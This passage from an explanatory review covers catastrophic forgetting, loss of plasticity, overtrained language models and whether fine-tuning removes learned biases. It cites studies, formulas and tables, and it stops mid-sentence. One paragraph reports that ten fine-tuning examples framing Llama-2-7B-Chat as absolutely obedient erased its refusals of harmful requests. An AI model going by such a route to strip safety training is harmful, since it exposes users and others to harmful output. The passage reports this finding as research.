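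The runs with 10 contradictions are the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. When all the weights were free to change, 10 contradictions did more damage than 1,000, which is odd if each contradiction causes some harm of its own. Clemente and colleagues chose their training settings based on how well the models learned 10,000 facts, and those settings may have been far too aggressive for 10. They tested small sets only with contradictions, so there is no result for 10 harmless facts to compare with.

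The models are also old and small by the standards of 2026, the largest having 6 billion parameters. The facts are one-line statements, and the models had learned the contradicted ones through recent fine-tuning, not pretraining. The contrast between 93 and 18 per cent is too large to dismiss, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a current model would lose from a few hundred corrections mixed with ordinary text.

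### Lost knowledge and lost access

Those retention figures count correct answers, but a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to answer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

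To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it at various points in training. They briefly retrained each copy on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the test answers, so a copy could get them right only if it still had them. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100 per cent in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent in the copy from the end of training. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task.

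The same researchers found a similar pattern in the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training the model on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the refusals may have taught the model simply to refuse instead of restoring what it had learned before.

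Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that old facts can even come back without retraining on old data. They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate pools. For example, the two groups might come from different sets of cities. They then trained the model on new people whose attributes came only from group B's pool. The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

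They explain this with a simplified memory in which each fact has a key (the numbers that represent the subject and the question) and a hidden state (the numbers from which the network computes the answer). Training on n new facts moves the hidden state h of an old fact a at the rate

dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) · Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

The sum runs over the new facts b. The dot product k_b · kₐ is the overlap between the new key and the old one, and δ_b is the slope of the new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. An old fact therefore changes in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the new keys. All questions about home towns have similar wording, so their keys overlap even when they are about different people.

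If the new answers all come from one pool, the slopes δ_b are mostly similar, and every old hidden state shifts in the same direction, towards that pool. The network then favors answers from that pool over answers from the other. But the differences between the old facts remain, because their hidden states all moved together.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less of that length for whatever distinguishes one fact from another. This helps while the model's individual guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the facts about them, the shift interferes with its predictions, and gradient descent reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss of old knowledge. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the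 average change in the output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The next experiment tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on real facts it already knew. When the model was trained on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, it lost the old facts and then recovered them, as before. When it was trained on real products and their manufacturers, it didn't recover them, probably because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and gradient descent never reverses it. Removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases but reduced recall of the new ones somewhat. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results come from one model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

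*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as damage to individual features, the patterns that a network represents internally. Training can shrink the capacity given to a feature, or it can leave the feature in place but disrupt how later layers use it. In the paper's toy model, greater depth made forgetting worse.

Some of the knowledge that Clemente and colleagues found missing may therefore still have been stored but inaccessible. Their "unrelated" facts came from the same dataset as the contradictions and had similar wording, and this kind of overlap produces a common shift. Without a recovery test, we can't tell how much was hidden and how much was erased. Likewise, a bias that disappears after training on contrary data may only be hidden by a common shift.

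### Where in a transformer the interference arises

Researchers disagree about which parts of a transformer are responsible for the forgetting. Zheng and colleagues point to the bottom layers, which are closest to the input. Freezing these layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11 to as much as 44 per cent. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) points to the early attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and the MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

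Mixture-of-experts models still forget a great deal, even though they send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, a separation that could protect old knowledge. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) proposes that this happens because attention has already mixed several signals together before the model chooses a subnetwork.

Han, Song and Park (2026) argue in *A Deafening Silence* that much of the disagreement comes from studies that measure how far weights moved, which doesn't necessarily match how much harm the movement did. They froze one group of weights at a time during training and measured how much forgetting that prevented. In their main test, they trained English-centred models on Korean text. The output embeddings are the weights that turn a hidden state into a score for each token. In five of six models, freezing the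 least active part of these embeddings prevented 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. The sixth model collapsed at its normal learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

The affected weights mostly belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. When the model gives an absent token a small probability p, the loss pushes that token's score down in proportion to p, and nothing pushes it back up. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the standard method for setting the size of each weight's step, divides by the recent size of the slopes, so a tiny push that always points the same way produces a nearly full-sized step. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, which Han and colleagues raised from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only. This prevented 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven stable settings, with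 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

A correction to a bias usually consists of ordinary words, so a more relevant test is Han and colleagues' fine-tuning of three models on English instructions. In that test, freezing the output embeddings prevented at most 12 per cent of the forgetting. Freezing the MLP blocks prevented 28 to 45 per cent but also reduced the new learning by 4 to 15 per cent. When the new data uses familiar vocabulary, much of the damage occurs in weights that also contribute to learning.

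Han and colleagues also tried to repair the output embeddings after training, by subtracting the drift shared by the absent tokens. This reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting, while Palit and colleagues restored most of their tracked facts with a similar-sounding edit. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Palit and colleagues edited the transformer's inner layers and tested recall of particular facts, whereas Han and colleagues edited the output embeddings and measured how well the model predicted old kinds of text.

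## Why long training can make a model harder to change

Long training can make a network harder to correct in two ways. The network may get worse at learning from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Or it may learn the new data well enough but lose more of its old knowledge in the process. In language models, this forgetting can grow until extra pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse, which is called catastrophic overtraining.

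The choice of remedy depends on which problem the model has, because smaller training steps can protect a fragile model but don't help a network that has stopped learning.

### Two thousand small tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its classes to make thousands of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the same small network on 1,200 pictures, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks didn't get harder over time. Each score covered only the current task, so forgetting earlier classes couldn't lower it.

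The network classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), a preprint of the same work, reports a fall from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. A linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels, also scored about 77 per cent when it started afresh on every task. Lower learning rates postponed the first network's decline but didn't prevent it.

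Dohare and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a developer's choice between updating a model and retraining it. They trained an 18-layer network on five classes of image, then added five more classes at a time, keeping all the earlier ones in the training data. After each addition, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same data. The earlier training helped until the network had about 40 classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

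### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in a simpler test. They trained a network on a sequence of 800 tasks that used the same handwritten digits but scrambled the pixels differently each time. Three things changed as the network lost plasticity.

Some units became inactive. The network used a common type of unit that outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and the slope of the loss is zero for every weight leading into it, so gradient descent stops changing those weights. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units became inactive this way.

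The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The learning rate has to be low enough for the steep directions, so progress along the flat ones is very slow.

Finally, the units became more alike. A measure of this is the effective rank of a layer. If pᵢ is the share of the layer's total output strength that comes from its i-th independent pattern, then

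effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four patterns with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A rank that low may be enough for the old task, but it leaves the network with few distinct features to use in learning a new one.

These changes explain only part of the problem. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but left all three measures about the same.

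In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove that a high effective rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a new task either. They construct a network whose features have an effective rank of n − 2 on n inputs, or 98 for 100 inputs. The new task gives different labels to two inputs that the features treat identically. Because the output weights start at zero, gradient descent can't change the features, and the network makes no progress at any learning rate. With high probability, a sufficiently wide network with random features almost solves the same task in one step.

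The construction is deliberately artificial, but it is relevant to correcting a bias because a model can be able to learn most new tasks and still struggle with a correction that depends on a distinction its features don't make. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the strength and consistency of the slopes on the new task itself. This measure was more reliable than the older ones at ranking networks by how well they would learn.

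### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing the slopes of the loss, and their version adds a steady supply of fresh units. It works like this:

- After each training step, the algorithm updates a usefulness score for every unit. The new score is 99 per cent of the old one plus 1 per cent of the unit's current contribution, which is the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
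- At a slow, fixed rate, it picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
- It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's answers until training gives it one.
- It protects new units from replacement for a set number of steps, because otherwise their score of zero would make them the next to go.

In the test with 100 image classes, the algorithm replaced roughly one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 steps, and the trained network no longer did worse than a fresh one. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network needed about 10 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while a fresh network needed about 125. Penalising large weights also kept accuracy up on the ImageNet tasks, but was less effective in some other tests.

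Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, because it scores units only by how useful they are for the current data. It probably wouldn't remove a learned bias either, because it replaces units with low scores, and the units that carry a bias are in regular use.

### When early training does lasting harm

Earlier, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams (2020) studied warm-starting, which means training a network on part of a dataset first and then continuing on all of it. Dohare and colleagues recount that the warm-started network could end up performing much worse than one trained on the full dataset from the beginning. This happened even though the later data didn't contradict the earlier data. Warm-started networks can still fit their training data but do worse on new examples, and Dohare and colleagues say it is unclear whether this has the same cause as the failure to learn later tasks.

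Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise to them. It also did well on Dohare and colleagues' image tasks, but only if the amount of noise was right.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto applied an idea from animal vision to neural networks. An animal that can't see clearly early in life may never develop normal sight, even if its eyes later recover. They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never reached normal accuracy. Blur later in training did much less harm, and training on upside-down pictures first had no lasting effect.

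The sharp pictures were a kind of correction that came too late. But most learned biases are probably more like the upside-down pictures, because the data that causes them still contains the detail a network needs to develop good features.

### Language models that break more easily

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned public snapshots from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training assistants, and chose the best learning rate for each snapshot.

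Before fine-tuning, the snapshots kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the snapshot with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the same level as a snapshot with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the gains from the second half of its pretraining did not last through fine-tuning.

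The differences are small, and they come from a single pretraining run. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images instead, longer pretraining didn't lower its score on the image tasks, though it did lower its scores on some text benchmarks.

Their explanation is that pretraining makes a model increasingly sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. In terms of the curvature formula for forgetting, the loss curves more sharply around the weights of a heavily trained model, so moving them the same distance raises the loss more.

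Springer and colleagues also derive the effect in a simplified linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If γ² is the variance of the noise and d is the width of the network, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

The σ² term is the gain from having learned the feature, and 2dγ²σ is the extra damage from the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. For a strong feature with σ = 2, the formula gives −3, so learning it is worthwhile. For a weak feature with σ = 0.25, it gives +0.06, so it would have been better to stop training earlier. Later features are weaker, so in long training the extra damage from noise eventually exceeds the gain from learning them.

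A fragile model can resist correction indirectly. A lower learning rate reduced the damage in Springer and colleagues' experiments, but sometimes at the cost of worse performance on the new task. A developer who keeps the steps small to protect a model's other abilities may therefore leave part of a bias in place, even though the model could have learned the correction. (Elasticity, a fine-tuned model's tendency to slip back towards its pretraining, is a separate effect.)

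### Too many tokens or too low a learning rate

The OLMo-1B snapshots also differed in learning rate, because developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay drives the fragility, not the number of tokens alone.

Their argument starts with a rule about gradient descent. In a valley of the loss with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows, so training can't settle there. The limit is a curvature of 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001. Lowering the rate therefore lets the weights move into sharper valleys, where later changes to the weights do more harm. Nobody has proved that this rule holds for large language models, since their training is more complicated.

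The best evidence comes from models that kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and then lowered it. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3-3B. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, and they still became more fragile when trained on more tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low rates.

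The learning rate during fine-tuning also mattered. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, at several learning rates. Among models that fitted the new training data equally well, those trained at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. Learning less from the new data is therefore not the only reason lower rates preserve these abilities.

Developers can also make a model less fragile by changing how they pretrain it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports more than 80 pretraining runs, some of which used a method that penalises sharp curvature. On a dataset of computer code, this method cut forgetting by 80 per cent at the same fine-tuning loss, and the advantage of such changes to pretraining grew with the number of tokens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues,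 2026) found that pulling the weights more strongly towards zero during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some base models that were worse before fine-tuning were better after it, so a developer who picks the base model with the lowest loss may pick one that is harder to correct.

Someone who has only the finished model cannot use these methods. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), switching gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss reduced the degradation that came with longer pretraining in the OLMo-1B snapshots. Constant replay of pretraining data also helped. So some of the damage comes from the abrupt switch, which a developer can avoid if suitable pretraining data is available.

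### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a cause in the MLP blocks of the two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For an input x, an MLP block computes

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

K and V are tables of weights, and f is a fixed non-linear function. Kim and colleagues treat each row of V as a "memory vector". The first part of the formula gives each memory vector a coefficient, which determines how much that vector contributes to the output.

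They averaged the size of each coefficient over about 2,000 training texts and converted the averages within each layer into shares pᵢ that add up to 1. Knowledge entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over all layers. It is high when a model draws on many memory vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in both models. Kim and colleagues suspected that the decline makes learning harder because the coefficients also determine how much each memory vector changes during training. If only a few vectors are active, new facts keep overwriting those same vectors.

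To test the effect on learning, they took snapshots from different stages of pretraining and trained them on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 invented passages, each repeated ten times. Late snapshots learned less from the passages, and their scores on six standard benchmarks fell more. Snapshots from around the middle of pretraining tended to finish with the best scores, so the late snapshots' smaller gains aren't only due to higher starting scores.

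Across the snapshots, knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. But many other things, including the learning rate, change steadily over a pretraining run and could produce similar correlations.

Kim and colleagues got better evidence by editing the model directly. In the final snapshot, they took the half of the memory vectors with the lowest coefficients and scaled up the weights in K that activate them. The model then generally learned more from the new data and forgot less. Making those vectors even less active had the opposite effect. However, even with the scaled-up weights, the final snapshot did worse than mid-training snapshots with similar knowledge entropy, and scaling up the weights tended to harm earlier snapshots. Low knowledge entropy therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

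Rofin and colleagues, by contrast, say heavily trained models learn new features more readily and lose old ones more quickly. They measured how quickly a model's internal features changed and how well it fitted the fine-tuning data, while Kim and colleagues tested what it could recall about invented passages. A model's features may change a lot without the model storing new facts well.

### One correction is not two thousand tasks

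Dohare and colleagues expected continual backpropagation to help little when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, because plasticity loss builds up over many tasks. A developer correcting one bias usually adds one more round of training, and the results from Dohare and colleagues suggest that earlier training helps in that round.

Results from image classifiers may be reversed in language models. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made small vision models more stable under fine-tuning, meaning that small disturbances had less effect on the final model, but could make the language models MultiBERT and OLMo less stable.

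Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

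At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, but all of them eventually got worse. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. It was small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure it. The usual explanations, inactive units and growing weights, didn't account for the decline because neither tracked it consistently across models.

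The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this fits Springer and colleagues' results, where the smaller OLMo model declined within 3 trillion tokens and the larger one didn't.

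The formula predicts that the decline starts at about 7 trillion tokens for the K2-Horizon model with 5.1 billion parameters, which was trained on 21.9 trillion. For the K2-Horizon model with 375 billion parameters, it predicts a start at about 240 trillion tokens, far more than the 17 trillion that model was trained on. By this estimate, the models at risk are small ones with very long training. But the formula is based on models with at most 314 million parameters, so the 240 trillion figure in particular is little more than a guess.

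Real pretraining mixes languages instead of presenting them one after another, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages at once. These models lost plasticity too, but the largest of the three lost it later. It began to learn Vietnamese more slowly than at the first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed data, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in sequence. The 475 billion tokens amount to more than 17,000 per parameter, about four times the ratio for the 5.1-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model.

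Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, may be a bigger risk than a single round of fine-tuning because the training data changes whenever the model's behaviour does, even if the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk using a standard method that developers also apply to language models. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units each, so this is weak evidence about large language models, but it gives developers a reason to test whether a model can still learn a correction after a long stage of reinforcement learning.

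## Why a classifier's shortcut can survive balanced data

A network that learns new data easily can still keep a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water. The water is then a shortcut, like the grass in the cow photographs. Researchers study this problem with the Waterbirds dataset and often judge a classifier by its accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

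A classifier may keep using the background to identify birds even after the obvious correction, which is to balance the data so that each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land. The background then no longer helps to predict the bird, but whether the classifier stops using it depends on what it learned earlier and whether it can find another way to fit the photographs that contradict the shortcut.

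### Why the easy cue wins

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that works, which researchers call simplicity bias. A patch of water is probably easier to detect than the shape of a bird's bill. A model with two weights shows why the easier cue can also hinder learning of the harder one.

The model computes a score, z = w_b·x_b + w_s·x_s, and gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The background input x_b is 3 on water and −3 on land. The shape input x_s is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background values are larger to represent an easier cue. The weights w_b and w_s both start at zero. Every bird in the training data has a matching background.

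The slope of the loss is (p − y)·x_b for the background weight and (p − y)·x_s for the shape weight, so the background weight grows three times as fast. When the model gives a waterbird on water a 99 per cent probability of being a waterbird, the background contributes 4.14 to the score and the shape only 0.46. For a waterbird on land, the background's contribution changes sign, so the probability is only 2.5 per cent.

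By then, the size of p − y has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, so the shape weight has almost stopped growing. This is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). That paper describes a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which light intensity revealed the label. The whiskers and outlines were still in the photographs, but the network didn't learn to use them.

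A small change in the data can cause starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift in the data allowed a straight line to separate them, it used only the horizontal position.

### Memorising the exceptions

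If the developer then trains the two-weight model on balanced data, the photographs with matching backgrounds hardly change the weights, because the magnitude of p − y is only 0.01. For photographs with mismatched backgrounds, it is about 0.975, so they lower the background weight and raise the shape weight. The correction works because a model with only these two weights can't fit a waterbird on land without relying on its shape.

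Every photograph contains details that no other photograph shares, such as a branch in one corner, and a large network can also link the label to those details. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares a simplified classifier trained with and without such details. Without them, the classifier learned the shortcut first and then switched to the real feature. When the details were present, it reached zero training loss by memorising the exceptions to the shortcut, but still failed on new exceptions.

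The number of exceptions matters. Suppose k photographs have mismatched backgrounds, the shape input has size s, and each photograph's unique details have size d. Leaving the background weight aside, one step of gradient descent improves the score of each mismatched photograph by an amount proportional to

k·s² + d²

The first term comes from the shape, which all the photographs share, and the second from the details unique to each one. If s is 1 and d is 10, the details contribute 20 times as much as the shape when there are five mismatched photographs. With 1,000 of them, the shape contributes ten times as much as the details. Adding new photographs increases the shape's contribution relative to the details. Repeating the same five, or giving them more weight in the loss, doesn't, because it multiplies both terms equally.

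This kind of memorisation also seems to occur in larger networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces it to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on the exceptions but have little effect on accuracy for other examples. The networks fitted the exceptions in training but did badly on similar examples in tests.

### A bias that outlasted balanced data

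Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained image classifier, which may already have learned shortcuts. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain why these shortcuts can survive in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* In a linear classifier, fine-tuning can't change the weight of a cue that never appears in the new data.

To test this in a deep network, they added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained an 18-layer network on the result. They then fine-tuned the network on other datasets that contained no yellow squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused more errors than it did in a network without the planted bias. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network. Most of the other network designs they tried were more resistant to the square when every layer could change.

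Next, they added yellow squares to the fine-tuning data, spread evenly across the classes so the square no longer predicted the class. Retraining the last layer on this data didn't fully remove the bias, but training the whole network did.

A more natural bias was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to classify 10,000 celebrity faces as young or old. Women made up 80 per cent of the young faces and 20 per cent of the old ones. They then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of young and old people within each sex. Women made up 50, 80 or 100 per cent of this second set. In all three cases, the network was more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Some of the bias therefore survived, though the comparison doesn't show whether most of it did.

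### A bias that small changes reduced

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion a year later in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They used 50-layer networks and always trained every layer. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. Then they fine-tuned each network on 1,024 faces to detect one of 11 attributes.

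Bias here is the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the network wrongly labels as having it. For seven attributes, the network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the others, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. More fine-tuning data closed the gap, which took about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

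To test a correction, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks with more standard pretraining on a dataset where women made up 20 per cent of the people with eye bags. The most accurate network wrongly reported eye bags on men far more often than on women. They then raised the women's share by choosing different photographs or reweighting the existing ones, and kept the test data the same. In this table, accuracy is the chance that the network ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

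| Women's share of faces with eye bags | Gap, different photographs | Accuracy | Gap, reweighted photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 | 45 points | 0.89 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 | 34 points | 0.89 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 | 17 points | 0.86 |

Changing the photographs reduced the gap more than reweighting did. One would expect this if the network had partly memorised the reweighted faces, though Wang and Russakovsky didn't test this explanation.

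Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped when the pretraining data lacked variety. Wang and Russakovsky took a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer regions, and fine-tuned it on 128 images of household objects. They tested it on Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse collection. Increasing Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning images from 10 to 20 per cent raised the network's accuracy from 8.4 to 21.7 per cent. A network pretrained on more diverse photographs scored 13.1 per cent with the 10 per cent share.

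### Why the two results differ

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. This explanation fits the yellow square experiment, where training every layer on balanced data removed the square's effect, but not the age and gender experiment, where the bias survived even when every layer could change.

The kind of bias probably matters more. Salman and colleagues' pretraining directly taught the network to link gender with age, and the fine-tuning task was also to judge age. Wang and Russakovsky's gender network learned to detect gender in pretraining, but that task didn't link gender to eye bags. The network could learn that link only from the fine-tuning data, which may have made it easier to change.

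Salman and colleagues used balanced fine-tuning data and found that some bias remained, whereas Wang and Russakovsky started with skewed fine-tuning data and reduced the skew. Part of the original 46-point gap must have come from that skew, so the improvement doesn't directly measure how much pretrained bias they overwrote.

Their results suggest that a developer could correct the bias Salman and colleagues found by training on more old women and young men than old men and young women. Salman and colleagues didn't test this, because they always used equal numbers of young and old faces within each sex.

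Both studies used image classifiers with at most a few dozen layers. Wang and Russakovsky expect other biases, such as stereotyped portrayals, to transfer differently. Social and cognitive biases in language models therefore need separate tests.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. If one of those features represents the bird's shape, the developer may only need to change its weight in the last layer. In the two-weight example, the shape contributed just 0.46 to the score, but multiplying that contribution by ten and the background's by zero would restore a probability of 99 per cent for waterbirds on both backgrounds.

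Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting. The developer retrains only the last layer of the network, using a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. The method matched or beat the best existing results on popular benchmarks. In large networks trained on ImageNet, a few minutes of retraining on one graphics processor reduced reliance on background and texture.

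This method's success is evidence that a network can learn the real feature even while it relies mainly on the shortcut. Gradient starvation often leaves the real feature only weakly learned. But if the earlier layers haven't learned that feature, or have mixed it with the shortcut, retraining the last layer can't recover it. This may be why retraining didn't fully remove the yellow-square bias.

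Later tests showed other limits. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that the method raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent and reduced it only slightly on birds with matching backgrounds. On photographs of skin lesions, where a visible patch was the shortcut, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell substantially, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The paper also questions whether the retrained networks stopped using every unwanted feature, since better accuracy on the worst group doesn't prove that they did.

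A useful feature can also exist in the middle of a network and disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained the final classifier on selected features from all the layers. This significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in several standard benchmarks.

### Balanced data on medical images

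Balanced data gave inconsistent results in medical imaging. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 45,000 skin photographs to tell melanoma from other lesions. They then fine-tuned it on about 3,600 photographs, with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients and the same mix of diagnoses in both groups. They ran similar tests for gender, and for age in chest X-rays.

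The table shows how far true and false positive rates differed between groups in photographs from other collections, so lower numbers are better. Each column names the attribute and the test collection.

| Method | Skin tone, Fitzpatrick-17k | Skin tone, DDI | Gender, Atlas | Age, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.159 | 0.113 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Whole network, balanced data | 0.160 | 0.141 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
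| Last layer only | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| SWiFT | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning the whole network on balanced data reduced the gender gap, barely changed two other gaps, and increased the skin-tone gap on DDI. Yan and colleagues conclude that balancing the data isn't enough once a model has learned a strong shortcut.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The balanced fine-tuning for skin tone took fewer than 600 steps, and the original training used a learning rate of only 0.0001. If fine-tuning used the same rate, it may have barely changed the weights, which would explain why the network's overall accuracy barely changed either. Wang and Russakovsky, by contrast, searched for the best learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1. The increase on DDI was also about the same size as the variation between repeated runs. On both skin-tone collections, the uncorrected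 network ranked lesions only slightly better than chance.

SWiFT, Yan and colleagues' own method, changes each weight according to how much it contributes to the bias. The algorithm estimates every weight's importance for the bias and for the diagnosis, using the squared slopes of a fairness penalty and of the ordinary loss. It then multiplies each update by

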